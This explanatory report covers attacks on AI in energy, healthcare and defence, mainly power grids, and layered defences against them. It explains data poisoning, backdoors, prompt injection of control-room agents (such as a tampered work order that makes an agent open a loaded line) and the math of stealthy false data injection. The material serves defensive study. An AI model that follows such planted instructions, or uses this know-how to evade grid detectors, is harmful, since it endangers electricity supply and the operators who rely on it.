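# AI security risks in energy, healthcare and defence, and how far layered defences reduce them

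## What is an attack on an AI system, and what is defence in depth?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems forecast and monitor power grids, advise clinicians and patients, and interpret sensor data for armed forces. Most use machine learning, in which software works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. An attacker who alters the examples, or finds inputs that the learned rule handles badly, can therefore make the system give wrong answers without breaking into the computer that runs it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. Its standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they act and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

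### Training and use

An AI model goes through two main stages, training and use. In training, developers give an algorithm a large set of examples, often labelled with the right answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to minimise its errors on those examples. In use, the trained model receives new inputs and returns predictions. For example, a spam filter is trained on messages that people have marked as spam or genuine, and then sorts new mail.

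Developers train large language models, which generate text, first on text from across the internet and then on smaller, better curated datasets. A different company often builds the final product. When someone uses the product, the model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and, in many products, documents or web pages that the software has fetched. Some products, called agents, also let the model use tools, for example to browse the web or run code.

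### Attacks on training

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails meant to mislead the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through. They didn't need to break into Google's systems, because Google kept updating the filter using incoming mail. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, also learned from messages from strangers. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

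Some poisoning degrades a model's performance overall, which tends to show up in routine accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the answers on a few chosen inputs and is much harder to spot. Few cases of either are documented because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but training on internet data makes that control easier to get. Publishers of large datasets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can decide what later downloaders receive.

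A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the false label and then misclassified any image that carried the patch. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. The attacker must act at both stages, first planting the backdoor in training and later getting the trigger in front of the working model. A model from an outside supplier can also already contain a backdoor, and researchers have built backdoors that survived further training by the buyer.

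### Attacks on a model in use

An evasion attack makes a model give a wrong output by changing its input rather than the model itself. For example, researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. In laboratories, attackers usually use computation to search for the smallest change that causes a wrong output. Criminals seem to put in less effort. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which Apruzzese and colleagues went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

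Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text or images that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's or operator's instructions. For example, a stranger could email someone whose AI assistant reads their mail, and include an instruction to forward certain messages to an outside address. The assistant has to read the email to do its job, and may carry out the instruction. The attack exploits a design flaw, which is that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel and the model can't reliably tell them apart. Sometimes the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past the restrictions on what a model will produce.

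### Theft at either stage

During training, stealing a model or its data is mostly conventional computer crime, in which an intruder copies the stored data or the finished weights. Once the model is in use, an attacker may need only to ask it questions. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles from language models by giving them a single sentence to continue. Membership inference is a narrower attack that reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data, but even that is a breach if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease.

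In model extraction, an attacker queries a model to work out its structure or parameters, or to build an imitation that performs about as well. Querying cannot produce an exact copy, according to a result that Vassilev and colleagues cite, but the attacker can test evasion attacks on an imitation in private and then try the successful ones on the original.

### Attacks with AI, and ordinary faults

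Everything described so far is an attack on AI. An attack carried out with AI uses it as a tool, and the target can be anything. A criminal who has a chatbot write a convincing email to a hospital clerk is attacking the hospital, even if the hospital owns no AI. An attack can also be both, as when researchers had one language model write jailbreaks against another while a third judged the results.

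Ordinary faults involve no attacker. The fault most often confused with an attack is drift, in which conditions move away from the training data and the model grows less accurate, as can happen after a factory changes its production process. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners in six other countries list drift separately from cybersecurity risks in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). However, drift and an attack may look the same to someone monitoring the system, and retraining the model, the usual remedy for drift, can expose it to attack. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their intrusion detectors on recent data to keep up with gradual changes in the equipment. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can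 teach the detector to overlook a real attack later.

### The threat profile

Attack names describe techniques, and a single event can involve several of them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker tampers with a source that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. Parts of this event would count as prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and deception of the operator. Comparing risks between sectors therefore requires describing the situation as well as the technique. A threat profile describes the situation in four parts: who would attack and why, what access they need, what harm a wrong output does and how fast, and how soon someone would notice.

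Attackers include opportunists, criminals, insiders, political activists and states. An attacker's motive gives some idea of how much effort to expect. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me found that users trying to claim pandemic unemployment benefits had made more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Fraud of this kind is only worth doing if it is cheap, but a state may spend far more on a single target.

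Access covers which parts of a system attackers can reach and what they know about it. Poisoning requires some control over training data, and evasion requires control over an input. Prompt injection can require control over only one web page that the model will read. Researchers call a test "white-box" when the attacker knows everything about the model and "black-box" when the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. White-box tests measure the worst case, so their success rates may overstate what an outsider could do. However, recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, which narrows the gap.

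The harm, and its speed, depend a good deal on whether a system belongs to information technology (IT) or operational technology (OT). IT handles information such as email, bills and records. OT consists of the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, down to the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly operates pumps, valves or breakers. In its 2023 guide to OT security, NIST draws these contrasts:

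| | IT | OT |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Some delay is acceptable | Response is time-critical |
| Main concern | Confidentiality and integrity of data | Human safety, then the physical process |
| Restarting | Usually acceptable | Often unacceptable; outages need days or weeks of planning |
| Software updates | Prompt, often automatic | Slow, after thorough testing |
| Component lifetime | 3–5 years | 10–15 years |

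A wrong command to a breaker takes effect at once, and operational technology (OT) is updated slowly, so known weaknesses can remain unfixed for a long time. CISA places predictive models mostly in the operational layers of an industrial site and language models mostly in its business systems. Where this division holds, poisoning and evasion are the more immediate dangers to equipment, while prompt injection threatens business systems first. The division is weaker at sites where language-model assistants advise control-room staff.

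Which defences can help depends partly on how quickly someone would notice the attack. Tay failed in public, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. A backdoor with a rare trigger doesn't affect everyday performance, so people may not notice it until it causes harm. Thapa and colleagues include the time from detection to containment among their five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure. If an attack does damage in seconds and staff need an hour to notice, only safeguards that don't rely on staff can prevent the damage.

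### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means arranging several different safeguards so that an attack must get past all of them to cause harm. Designers adopted the idea at the start of nuclear power, according to GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*. Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, traces its five-level form to a 1988 report, two years after the Chernobyl accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes consecutive, independent levels that would all have to fail before people or the environment were harmed.

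Independence between layers is hard to achieve even against accidents, and GlobalSpec treats it as an aim that designers cannot always meet. It is harder still against attackers, because the 1988 principle dealt with unplanned human and mechanical failures, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defences and changes the attack to suit them. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, argues that the physical barriers around a nuclear site are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder and must be combined with a response. If that response fails, all the barriers lose much of their value. Engineers call a single event or weakness that defeats several layers at once a common-cause failure, and it can make a set of safeguards much less effective than their number suggests.

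### Five kinds of layer

Securing data and suppliers comes first, because it can stop poisoning and backdoors before the model is in use. Developers can restrict who may change the training data, record where the data came from and filter out suspicious examples, though filters catch bulk poisoning more reliably than a few careful insertions. A publisher can also issue a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which lets the recipient check that a file has not changed since publication, but not that the original was clean. When an operator buys AI, CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose what AI their products contain and where the models run.

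Hardening the model means changing it so that attacks succeed less often. In adversarial training, developers generate attack examples during training and teach the model to answer them correctly. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most frequent answer. It comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only for alterations up to a certain size. Both methods usually reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Many other proposals have failed under serious testing. For example, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed to defeat them.

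A filter can check the model's inputs and outputs. It may be a second model that looks for malicious requests, or a simple rule that rejects values outside a safe range. Vassilev and colleagues present such detectors as a form of defence in depth but warn that they may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A check that uses separate evidence is more likely to work, and CISA suggests training staff to compare AI output with readings from other temperature or vibration sensors, or with their own senses.

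Limiting what the system may do assumes that the model will sooner or later produce a malicious output. An email assistant without permission to send mail cannot forward anything to an attacker, even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so. For OT, CISA advises pushing data out to the AI, so that it has no standing access to the control network, and keeping a person involved in active control. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Strict permissions work even when nobody has recognised the attack, whereas a filter has to recognise an attack to block it. But they also make the system less useful, and the protection from human approval depends on how well the approver can judge the AI's recommendation.

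Detection with recovery deals with attacks that get through. It includes logs, alarms for unusual behaviour and a fallback. A fallback is the non-AI procedure or safe condition that a system returns to when operators doubt its AI or switch it off. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for going back to non-AI systems. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI lose the skill of running equipment by hand, so even a well-planned fallback may fail when it is needed unless people practise it.

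One way to test whether these layers work is to use a red team, a group of people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Its results are most informative when its members know the defences and adapt their attacks to them. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the system is safe. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, more resources or better luck could exploit.

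## How can an attacker make the AI in a power grid fail?

Grid operators must match generation to demand from moment to moment while keeping voltages and line flows within limits. Machine learning now supports several parts of that work, most of which don't involve controlling equipment directly. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), written for a task force of the engineering society IEEE, lists the main uses and what an attack on each could cause. The table below follows that list and adds a last column showing whether a wrong output could operate equipment without a person's approval, which depends on how a utility connects the software.

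| Use | What an attack could cause | Could it move equipment by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of load, wind and solar power | Wrong generation schedules and reserves | Indirectly, if other software turns forecasts into settings |
| Maintenance prediction | Needless repairs or unexpected breakdowns | No |
| Fault and intrusion detection | Attacks that nobody notices | Only if an alarm triggers an automatic response |
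| Grid control | Unsafe or destabilising actions | Yes |
| Language-model assistants for operators | Wrong operational advice | Only if the assistant can send commands |
| Customer chatbots | Wrong billing information, stolen passwords | No |

Voltage control is the clearest case of a model acting alone. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a controller that reads voltages across a local network and sets its solar inverters, capacitor banks, transformer taps and batteries once an hour. Zografopoulos and colleagues expect language models to support decisions in the near term, such as by explaining why a forecast looks unusual, rather than control the grid autonomously. However, *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compares five research prototypes that use language models for grid work, and four of them can already carry out actions as well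 as recommend them.

### False data injection

The best-known attack on grid data targets state estimation, the calculation of a whole grid's electrical condition from a limited set of meter readings. The attack works even if the target uses no machine learning, but it matters for AI security because researchers have trained detectors to catch it, and because voltage controllers and other software rely on the estimates it corrupts.

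The unknowns in the simplest version of state estimation are voltage angles. Voltage in an alternating-current grid rises and falls many times a second, and the angle measures how far one bus (a junction of lines, generators or loads) runs ahead of or behind another. Power flows from the bus that is ahead to the bus that is behind. To a good approximation, the flow on a line equals the difference between the two angles divided by the line's reactance, which is its opposition to alternating current. All the readings together then satisfy

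z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown angles and e is measurement noise. H is a matrix that depends only on the layout of the grid, the reactances of its lines and the positions of its meters.

Utilities install more meters than there are unknowns, so the readings never agree perfectly. The software chooses the angles that fit them best by least squares, x̂ = Kz, with K = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. (Real estimators give accurate meters more weight, which does not change the argument.) It then computes the residual, r = z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the readings and the values implied by those angles. A large residual sets off a bad-data alarm. This check works well against a broken meter, because its reading usually conflicts with those of its neighbours.

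False data injection means falsifying meter readings so that they stay consistent with one another and pass the grid's error check. The attacker chooses a false shift in the angles, c, and adds a = Hc to the readings. Multiplying out K shows that KH is the identity matrix, so

new estimate = K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residual = z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The attack shifts the estimate by exactly the amount the attacker chose and leaves the residual unchanged, whatever the noise. Liu, Reiter and Ning published this result in 2009. A stricter alarm threshold does not help, because the threshold applies to the residual.

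### An example with three buses

Take a grid of three buses in which a line of reactance 1 joins each pair and a meter measures the flow on each line. Bus 1 is the reference, with angle 0. The true angles are −0.1 at bus 2 and −0.2 at bus 3, so the flows are

P12 = 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1

P13 = 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2

P23 = −0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.1

With three readings and two unknown angles, the readings must satisfy one condition. The angle difference from bus 1 to bus 3 must be the same whether calculated directly or through bus 2, so P13 must equal P12 + P23. The table shows what happens when an attacker changes the readings, assuming no noise.

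| | True readings | P13 raised by 0.05 | P13 and P23 both raised by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P13 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P23 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Estimated angle at bus 2 | −0.100 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Estimated angle at bus 3 | −0.200 | −0.233 | −0.250 |
| Size of residual | 0 | 0.029 | 0 |

If the attacker raises only P13, the readings violate the condition by 0.05. Least squares spreads this discrepancy evenly over the three readings, about 0.017 each, so the residual has length 0.05/√3, or about 0.029. This triggers the alarm if normal noise produces residuals of around 0.01. If the attacker raises P13 and P23 together, which is c = (0, −0.05) in the notation above, the condition still holds, since 0.25 = 0.10 + 0.15. The residual is then zero, but the estimated angle at bus 3 is wrong by 0.05.

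Bus 3 receives all its power over two lines, so the true load there is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The falsified readings add up to 0.4, so operators would think that customers at bus 3 were drawing a third more power than they really were. They might then start up generation or reroute flows to meet demand that does not exist.

Two tamper-proof meters would block every attack of this kind on this grid. A hidden attack has to change the readings by Hc, which here means changing P12 by −c₂, P13 by −c₃ and P23 by c₂ − c₃, where c₂ and c₃ are the false shifts at buses 2 and 3. If the attacker cannot change P12 or P13, both shifts must be zero, so no hidden attack is possible. The same holds for any other pair of meters, because setting any two of these changes to zero makes both shifts zero. One protected meter is not enough. For example, protecting only P12 would not have stopped the attack in the table,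 which left that reading unchanged.

In general, the protected meters must supply as many independent equations as there are unknown angles, which is 299 for a grid of 300 buses. Even then, an attacker could add errors small enough to pass as noise.

### What the attacker must know and control

To calculate Hc exactly, the attacker needs H, and so must know the layout, the reactances and the meter positions. The attacker must also be able to rewrite every reading that the chosen shift affects. These readings can be few and local, because shifting the angle at a single bus changes only the flow readings on the lines that meet there and the readings of any meters that record total power at that bus or its immediate neighbours. Real estimators use the full alternating-current equations, in which the right alteration depends on the present state of the grid, so the attacker needs a fair idea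 of that state too.

Later research has reduced how much an attacker needs to know. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (Du, Pierrou and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that does not require line parameters, though the attacker must still know how the buses in the target area connect. Newer attacks do not require that knowledge either and instead learn the relations between readings from past data. The attacker still needs access to the meters or to the communication links that carry their readings.

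### Fooling the detectors

Because the residual check cannot catch false readings that agree with each other, researchers have trained detectors to look for other signs of them, such as an implausible pattern over the day. An attacker must then pass both checks at once, and attack methods borrowed from image recognition do badly at this. These methods can fool an image classifier by changing every pixel slightly, with no visible effect. When applied to meter readings, they make the readings disagree with each other, which the residual check can detect. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe tests in which the residual crossed its alarm threshold before the attack could fool the trained detector often enough to be useful.

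To evade a learned detector without failing the residual check, researchers started with a false data injection that already passes the check and added only changes that keep it passing. But the more reliably such an attack evades the detector, the less of the intended shift in the grid's estimated state usually remains.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an attacker could get with much less knowledge. The tests used the IEEE 300-bus system, a standard test grid, with a year of hourly demand data from PJM, a US transmission operator. Sensors were installed at 87 of the buses, and the attacker controlled the sensors at 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of them. The attacker could read those sensors' past and present values but knew nothing about the grid's layout, its estimator or its detectors.

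The attack used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces false readings and another is trained to distinguish them from genuine ones. Past data was also used to model how power readings vary with voltages. Training penalised false readings that broke those relations, and a further rule kept each reading within its historical range.

Ten learned detectors missed the attack 84% of the time on average, even though their training data included examples of it. Islam and colleagues had set the detectors to raise false alarms on about 5% of normal hours. An attacker who controlled just nine sensors could evade detection 82% of the time. Two versions of the residual check missed 83% and 86% of the attacks. Detectors that also test whether readings obey the physics of the grid did much better against older attacks. One such attack evaded an ordinary detector 90% of the time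 but evaded the physics-informed version only 12% of the time. The new attack still succeeded 74% of the time against the best physics-informed detector.

The attack greatly distorted the operators' picture of the grid, with errors in estimated load averaging 22% of total demand, or about 4.1 gigawatts. That figure adds up the errors at every bus regardless of direction, so 100 megawatts shown at the wrong bus count twice. Most of the errors cancelled out in the total, so the next generation schedule could have been off by only about 15 megawatts in either direction. Load in the wrong place can still matter, because operators use the location of load to judge which lines are close to overloading. However, Islam and colleagues did not simulate the scheduling that would have followed, so they did not measure any resulting damage. Their attack also only approximated the grid's physics and did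 not enforce the full alternating-current equations.

### Feeding forecasts false inputs

An attacker may be able to mislead a load forecast without accessing the grid's own network, because load depends heavily on the weather and utilities often get their weather data from outside services. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, argue that this makes weather inputs easier to tamper with than readings from the utility's own sensors. They studied restoration after a blackout, when a utility may split a local network into several microgrids and reconnect customers in stages. The planning software uses forecasts to estimate how much load each stage will pick up.

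The attacker in Chao and colleagues' study could query the forecasting model but could not see inside it. The attacker used small changes to find which weather values most affected the forecast, then altered only those. Chao and colleagues ran the resulting plans on a modified version of the IEEE 123-node feeder, a standard model of a local network, and checked them against limits on voltage, line loading and how quickly power sources can raise their output.

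In the worst-affected microgrid, four altered weather values were enough to make the plan fail at its second stage, leaving 81% of the load without power. A second microgrid lost 22% of its load after six altered values, a third lost about 1% after eight, and the fourth restored its full load.

The 81% reflects the plan's small margin as well as the attack. In a run with eight altered values, the worst-affected microgrid had to serve 2,844 kilowatts instead of the forecast 2,822, a difference of less than 1%, and its power sources could not increase their output fast enough to cover the gap. Load forecasts are commonly wrong by more than that without an attack, so a plan with this little margin could fail on an ordinary day. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecast would be accurate apart from the attack. The experiment does show that a very small error is enough if the attacker can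 choose where it falls.

Other studies have altered the inputs to weather and price forecasts. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) found that carefully crafted false observations could change the extreme-weather forecasts of diffusion models such as GenCast, with little effect on the overall statistics of the input data. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examines the price forecasts that help large customers decide when to use electricity. It assumes that input changes larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation would be detected.

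### A backdoor in a forecast

An attacker who changes live inputs can influence the model only while they have access. Poisoning the training data can have a more lasting effect. In the simplest case, the attacker inflates the historical load records, and a model trained on them keeps overestimating demand. Staff might notice this constant error, which a backdoor avoids.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, planted backdoors in models that forecast renewable generation and other local resources a day ahead. Their attacker could alter the training data and see the inputs and outputs of the forecasting model and the planning software, but not the model's inner workings. They searched for the forecasting error that would do the most harm to the plan, including the hours when it should occur, whereas earlier backdoors were designed to cause a large error. Changing the recent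 measurements fed to the working model triggered the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on four standard local networks with 13 to 123 buses. The hardest planning task combined voltage control, batteries and the charging of electric vehicles. With the trigger present, running the network cost on average 27.8% more than the best possible plan, compared with 3.1% more for a clean model. Violations of operating limits rose from 0.14% to 0.48%, so the attack raised costs more than it endangered the network. In one simulated day, the model predicted too much solar power, so the batteries stored too little energy for the evening. The network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt the charging of many vehicles. When they assumed that the network could not interrupt charging, the planning software found no workable solution.

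The attack was also hard to detect. Two anomaly detectors did no better than chance at identifying the poisoned samples. Chen and colleagues kept the false patterns physically plausible and found almost no obvious violations, while two older backdoor methods sometimes produced visible errors, such as solar power at night.

### Misleading a controller

A forecast passes through planning software before it affects equipment, but a learned controller acts on its inputs directly. Chung and Zhang attacked their voltage controller by altering the voltage readings it received. Their attacker knew everything about the model and used this to find the changes most likely to produce a bad action. The attack increased the number of voltage violations over the test period from 650 to 5,437, or from about one every two hours to between four and five an hour.

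This is a white-box result, so it is a worst case. The changes to the readings were also large, up to 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the normal voltage. Chen and colleagues use a permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05 in their tests, so a single false reading could be off by the full width of that range. Chung and Zhang simulated the network's response with the full power-flow equations, but they limited only the size of the changes and did not require the false readings to agree with one another. A residual check like the one described above might therefore have caught many of them. The experiment shows how badly the controller behaves when given false readings, but not that an attacker could get such readings past a utility's other checks.

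### The control-room assistant

Language-model assistants have a different weakness, because they read documents that other people have written. The hypothetical misled grid assistant mentioned earlier comes from Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It helps a transmission operator sort incidents, plan maintenance and make decisions, drawing on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout, suppliers' advisories and internal procedures. The attacker may tamper with any of these documents, perhaps at the supplier.

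The unsafe advice could be a switching action that seems to follow normal procedure, so an operator worn down by alarms could easily accept it. The action puts extra strain on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other software reuses the same false information, which makes the cause harder to find. It may also be unclear whether the utility or the supplier is responsible for fixing the problem.

Rafy gives a hypothetical example in which a tampered work order tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command is correctly formed and names a real line, so it would pass a format check, but opening the line could overload others or cut off part of the network. In one condition of Rafy's simulations, 84% of the proposed actions are unsafe. Rafy assumed that rate to test a safeguard, so it does not measure how often a real language model would follow hidden instructions.

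### The energy threat profile

States have the most to gain from disrupting a grid. *A Global Analysis of Cyber Threats to the Energy Sector* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2025) describes state-backed groups that spy on energy companies or try to disrupt an adversary's supply. Criminals mostly want ransoms, and energy ranked only 19th out of 25 sectors by number of ransomware victims in 2023. Activists attack companies over fossil fuels. Attackers could also profit directly from false data. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (Mohammad, 2018) showed how an attacker could falsify line flows to shift electricity prices at chosen buses to suit bids they had already placed.

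The evidence that grid AI can fail under attack comes from simulations. The documented attacks on grids have been conventional intrusions, including those on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 and a campaign against 22 Danish power companies that began in May 2023, in which the intruders exploited a known type of software flaw in unpatched systems. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) reports that a cyberattack hit a major US provider of load forecasts in 2018, but this does not show that anyone altered a forecast.

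The access an attacker needs depends on the attack. Weather feeds and suppliers' documents lie outside the utility's network, so they are probably the easiest targets. A backdoor requires access to the training data and, later, to the live measurements. False data injection requires control of particular meters or their communication links. An intruder with that much access might find it simpler to send commands directly to the breakers, if the control system accepts them. Attacking the AI makes more sense for someone who can reach only the data, or who wants the result to look like an ordinary mistake.

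The harm ranges from higher costs to loss of supply, and how quickly it occurs depends on how directly the model controls the equipment. A misled controller can cause harm at its next step, which was within an hour in Chung and Zhang's test and could be much sooner elsewhere. A false forecast for the next day leaves hours for someone to correct it. Operators restoring power after a blackout have less time and less spare generation, so a small error can do more damage than on a normal day. Bad advice from an assistant takes effect as soon as an operator acts on it.

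How soon anyone would notice a false output depends on whether it can be checked against actual conditions. A forecast can be compared with the actual load or sunshine when its hour arrives, so a large error becomes obvious, though staff may put it down to bad luck or drift. Voltage violations show up on any meter the attacker does not control. A false state estimate could go unnoticed for longer, because operators judge the condition of the grid largely from the readings the attacker has falsified. If a backdoor's trigger appears only once, staff may never inspect the model because of a single bad forecast.

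## What layers protect AI in the power grid, and have they been tested?

A wrong output from an AI system does physical harm only if nothing stops it before it reaches equipment, so much of a utility's protection lies in the network and machinery around the AI. Engineers often describe that network with the Purdue model, which ranks its parts by distance from the physical process, with field devices at level 0 and business systems at levels 4 and 5. The table summarises where CISA and its partner agencies place AI among these levels in their December 2025 guidance.

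| Level | What it contains | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, and the actuators that move equipment | Supplies data for training models |
| 1: Local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state |
| 2: Local supervision | Control software and operators' screens for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
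| 3: Site-wide supervision | Site-wide operations software and stores of past data | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5: Business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of exported OT data |

The ranking protects equipment because traffic between levels should pass through a few guarded connections. An intruder who takes over an office computer must still cross several of them to reach a breaker. AI can remove some of this protection. Models often need data from several levels, and CISA notes that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A level 1 device that connects directly to its vendor bypasses the guarded connections above it.

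### The layers in CISA's guidance

The guidance is voluntary and covers the whole life of an AI system, beginning with whether to install one. CISA asks operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job, since that would avoid the risk of an attack on the model. In its fictional example, a utility considers using AI to predict generator failures. The system must give 30 days' warning, reduce downtime by 25% and rarely raise false alarms. The only risk listed in that part of the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. A utility concerned about attackers would also need to consider the opposite error, in which a tampered model reports a failing generator as healthy.

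The next layer protects data. Network diagrams and other engineering records stay useful to an attacker for years. Voltage and temperature readings lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them much longer. Keeping both kinds of data under the utility's control makes false data injection harder to plan, because many such attacks require knowledge of the grid's layout. Access controls also hinder poisoning by outsiders, though they do little against an insider with permission to edit the records.

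CISA also wants vendors to warn customers if they find that their AI can give improper advice, and to let operators switch AI features off. It suggests that operators ask whether a product can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud. These measures help once someone has found a flaw, but they don't protect against a backdoor that the vendor doesn't know about.

CISA advises utilities to treat AI connected to their control systems like any other new operational technology (OT) equipment. Staff should check that the AI responds fast enough and works with older devices. Remote connections should go through the existing demilitarised zone (a buffer network between OT and the business side) or a jump host (a controlled computer that remote users must log in to first). This would stop an attacker from getting in through an unguarded AI connection.

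Testing should start away from the live system, with simple simulations that developers can repeat quickly. More realistic trials follow, including some with real hardware attached, before the AI moves into production for further tests. This sequence should catch a model that is too slow, incompatible or inaccurate, but it may miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test data, as Thapa and colleagues point out. CISA also recommends regular red teaming, but a red team would have to guess the trigger or find some other sign of the backdoor.

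Once the AI is running, CISA recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and logging the components' inputs and outputs. The AI should have its own identity in the logs so investigators can tell its actions from those of staff. Logs may not prevent the first bad decision, but they can help staff trace it to a falsified input or a tampered document.

CISA also tells operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real problems occur. A detector that wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of normal hours, the rate Islam and colleagues used in their simulations, would produce about 438 false alarms a year, more than one a day. If the only attack that year lasted an hour, at most one alarm would be genuine, and staff might well have stopped paying attention by then.

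Human approval works best when there is time for it. If a model only makes recommendations, CISA suggests sending them through the utility's existing process for approving changes, where engineers can reject a bad one. CISA is more cautious about models that act directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. For these models, it suggests bringing in a person when a value crosses a safety threshold, when another sensor disagrees or when the system changes state. A second sensor could have exposed many of the false voltage readings in Chung and Zhang's simulation, if the attacker did not control it too. CISA encourages tools that explain a model's decisions, but considers it an open question whether they are good enough for OT.

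CISA expects that, as operators gain experience, they can shift from fixed safety thresholds to anomaly detection, which can recognise more complicated faults. However, an attacker may be able to fool a learned detector with inputs that a fixed threshold would catch. Operators can keep that protection by retaining the fixed thresholds as a backup to the detector.

The last layer is the fallback. Because AI adds new ways for a system to fail, CISA wants operators' safety and incident plans to include how to bypass or replace the AI. A fallback can limit the damage from any kind of attack, including one nobody anticipated, but only after someone or something recognises that the AI is wrong.

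### How physical limits contain a wrong output

Several other layers contain no AI. A protective relay measures current or voltage at its own location and opens a breaker when the measurements cross set limits. It reacts to a short circuit in a fraction of a second and to an overload more slowly. Because it does not use the model's output, it can protect a line from a bad command even when neither the model nor the operator has detected a problem.

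A relay can protect a line and still leave customers without power. In the three-bus grid described earlier, all the load, 0.3, is at bus 3, which receives 0.2 directly from bus 1 and 0.1 from bus 1 through bus 2. Suppose each line can carry 0.25 and a misled assistant recommends opening the line from bus 1 to bus 3. Every line is within its limit when the operator agrees, but the full 0.3 must then flow through bus 2, which overloads both remaining lines. If the overload persists, a relay disconnects one of them and bus 3 loses its supply.

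Software that calculates the new flows before allowing the switch would prevent this, since 0.3 is more than 0.25. But it relies on the state estimate. If an attacker had lowered all three meter readings by a third, the readings would still be consistent, the load would appear to be 0.2, and the software would allow the switch. The relay complements the software because it doesn't use the estimate and would still measure the true current.

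A hard operating limit, such as a cap on a battery's output, restricts what the model can command. An attacker who controls the model can still choose the most harmful action within the limit, and how harmful that is depends on conditions at the time. For example, discharging a battery at midday may be within its limits but leave it empty for the evening peak.

Some attacks do their damage through a series of permitted actions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid. Its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) includes a hypothetical case in which poisoned training data makes an automatic voltage system move transformer tap changers back and forth, causing instability and unplanned load shedding. A tap changer adjusts voltage in small steps. If each step is 0.625% and the voltage may vary by 5% either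 way, the system can move eight steps up or down from normal, so it can swing repeatedly between the two extremes, 16 steps apart, without leaving the permitted range.

A second limit, on the rate of change, would help. If the equipment could move no more than two steps an hour, each full swing would take eight hours, which would give staff time to notice, but the equipment would also respond slowly to a genuine problem.

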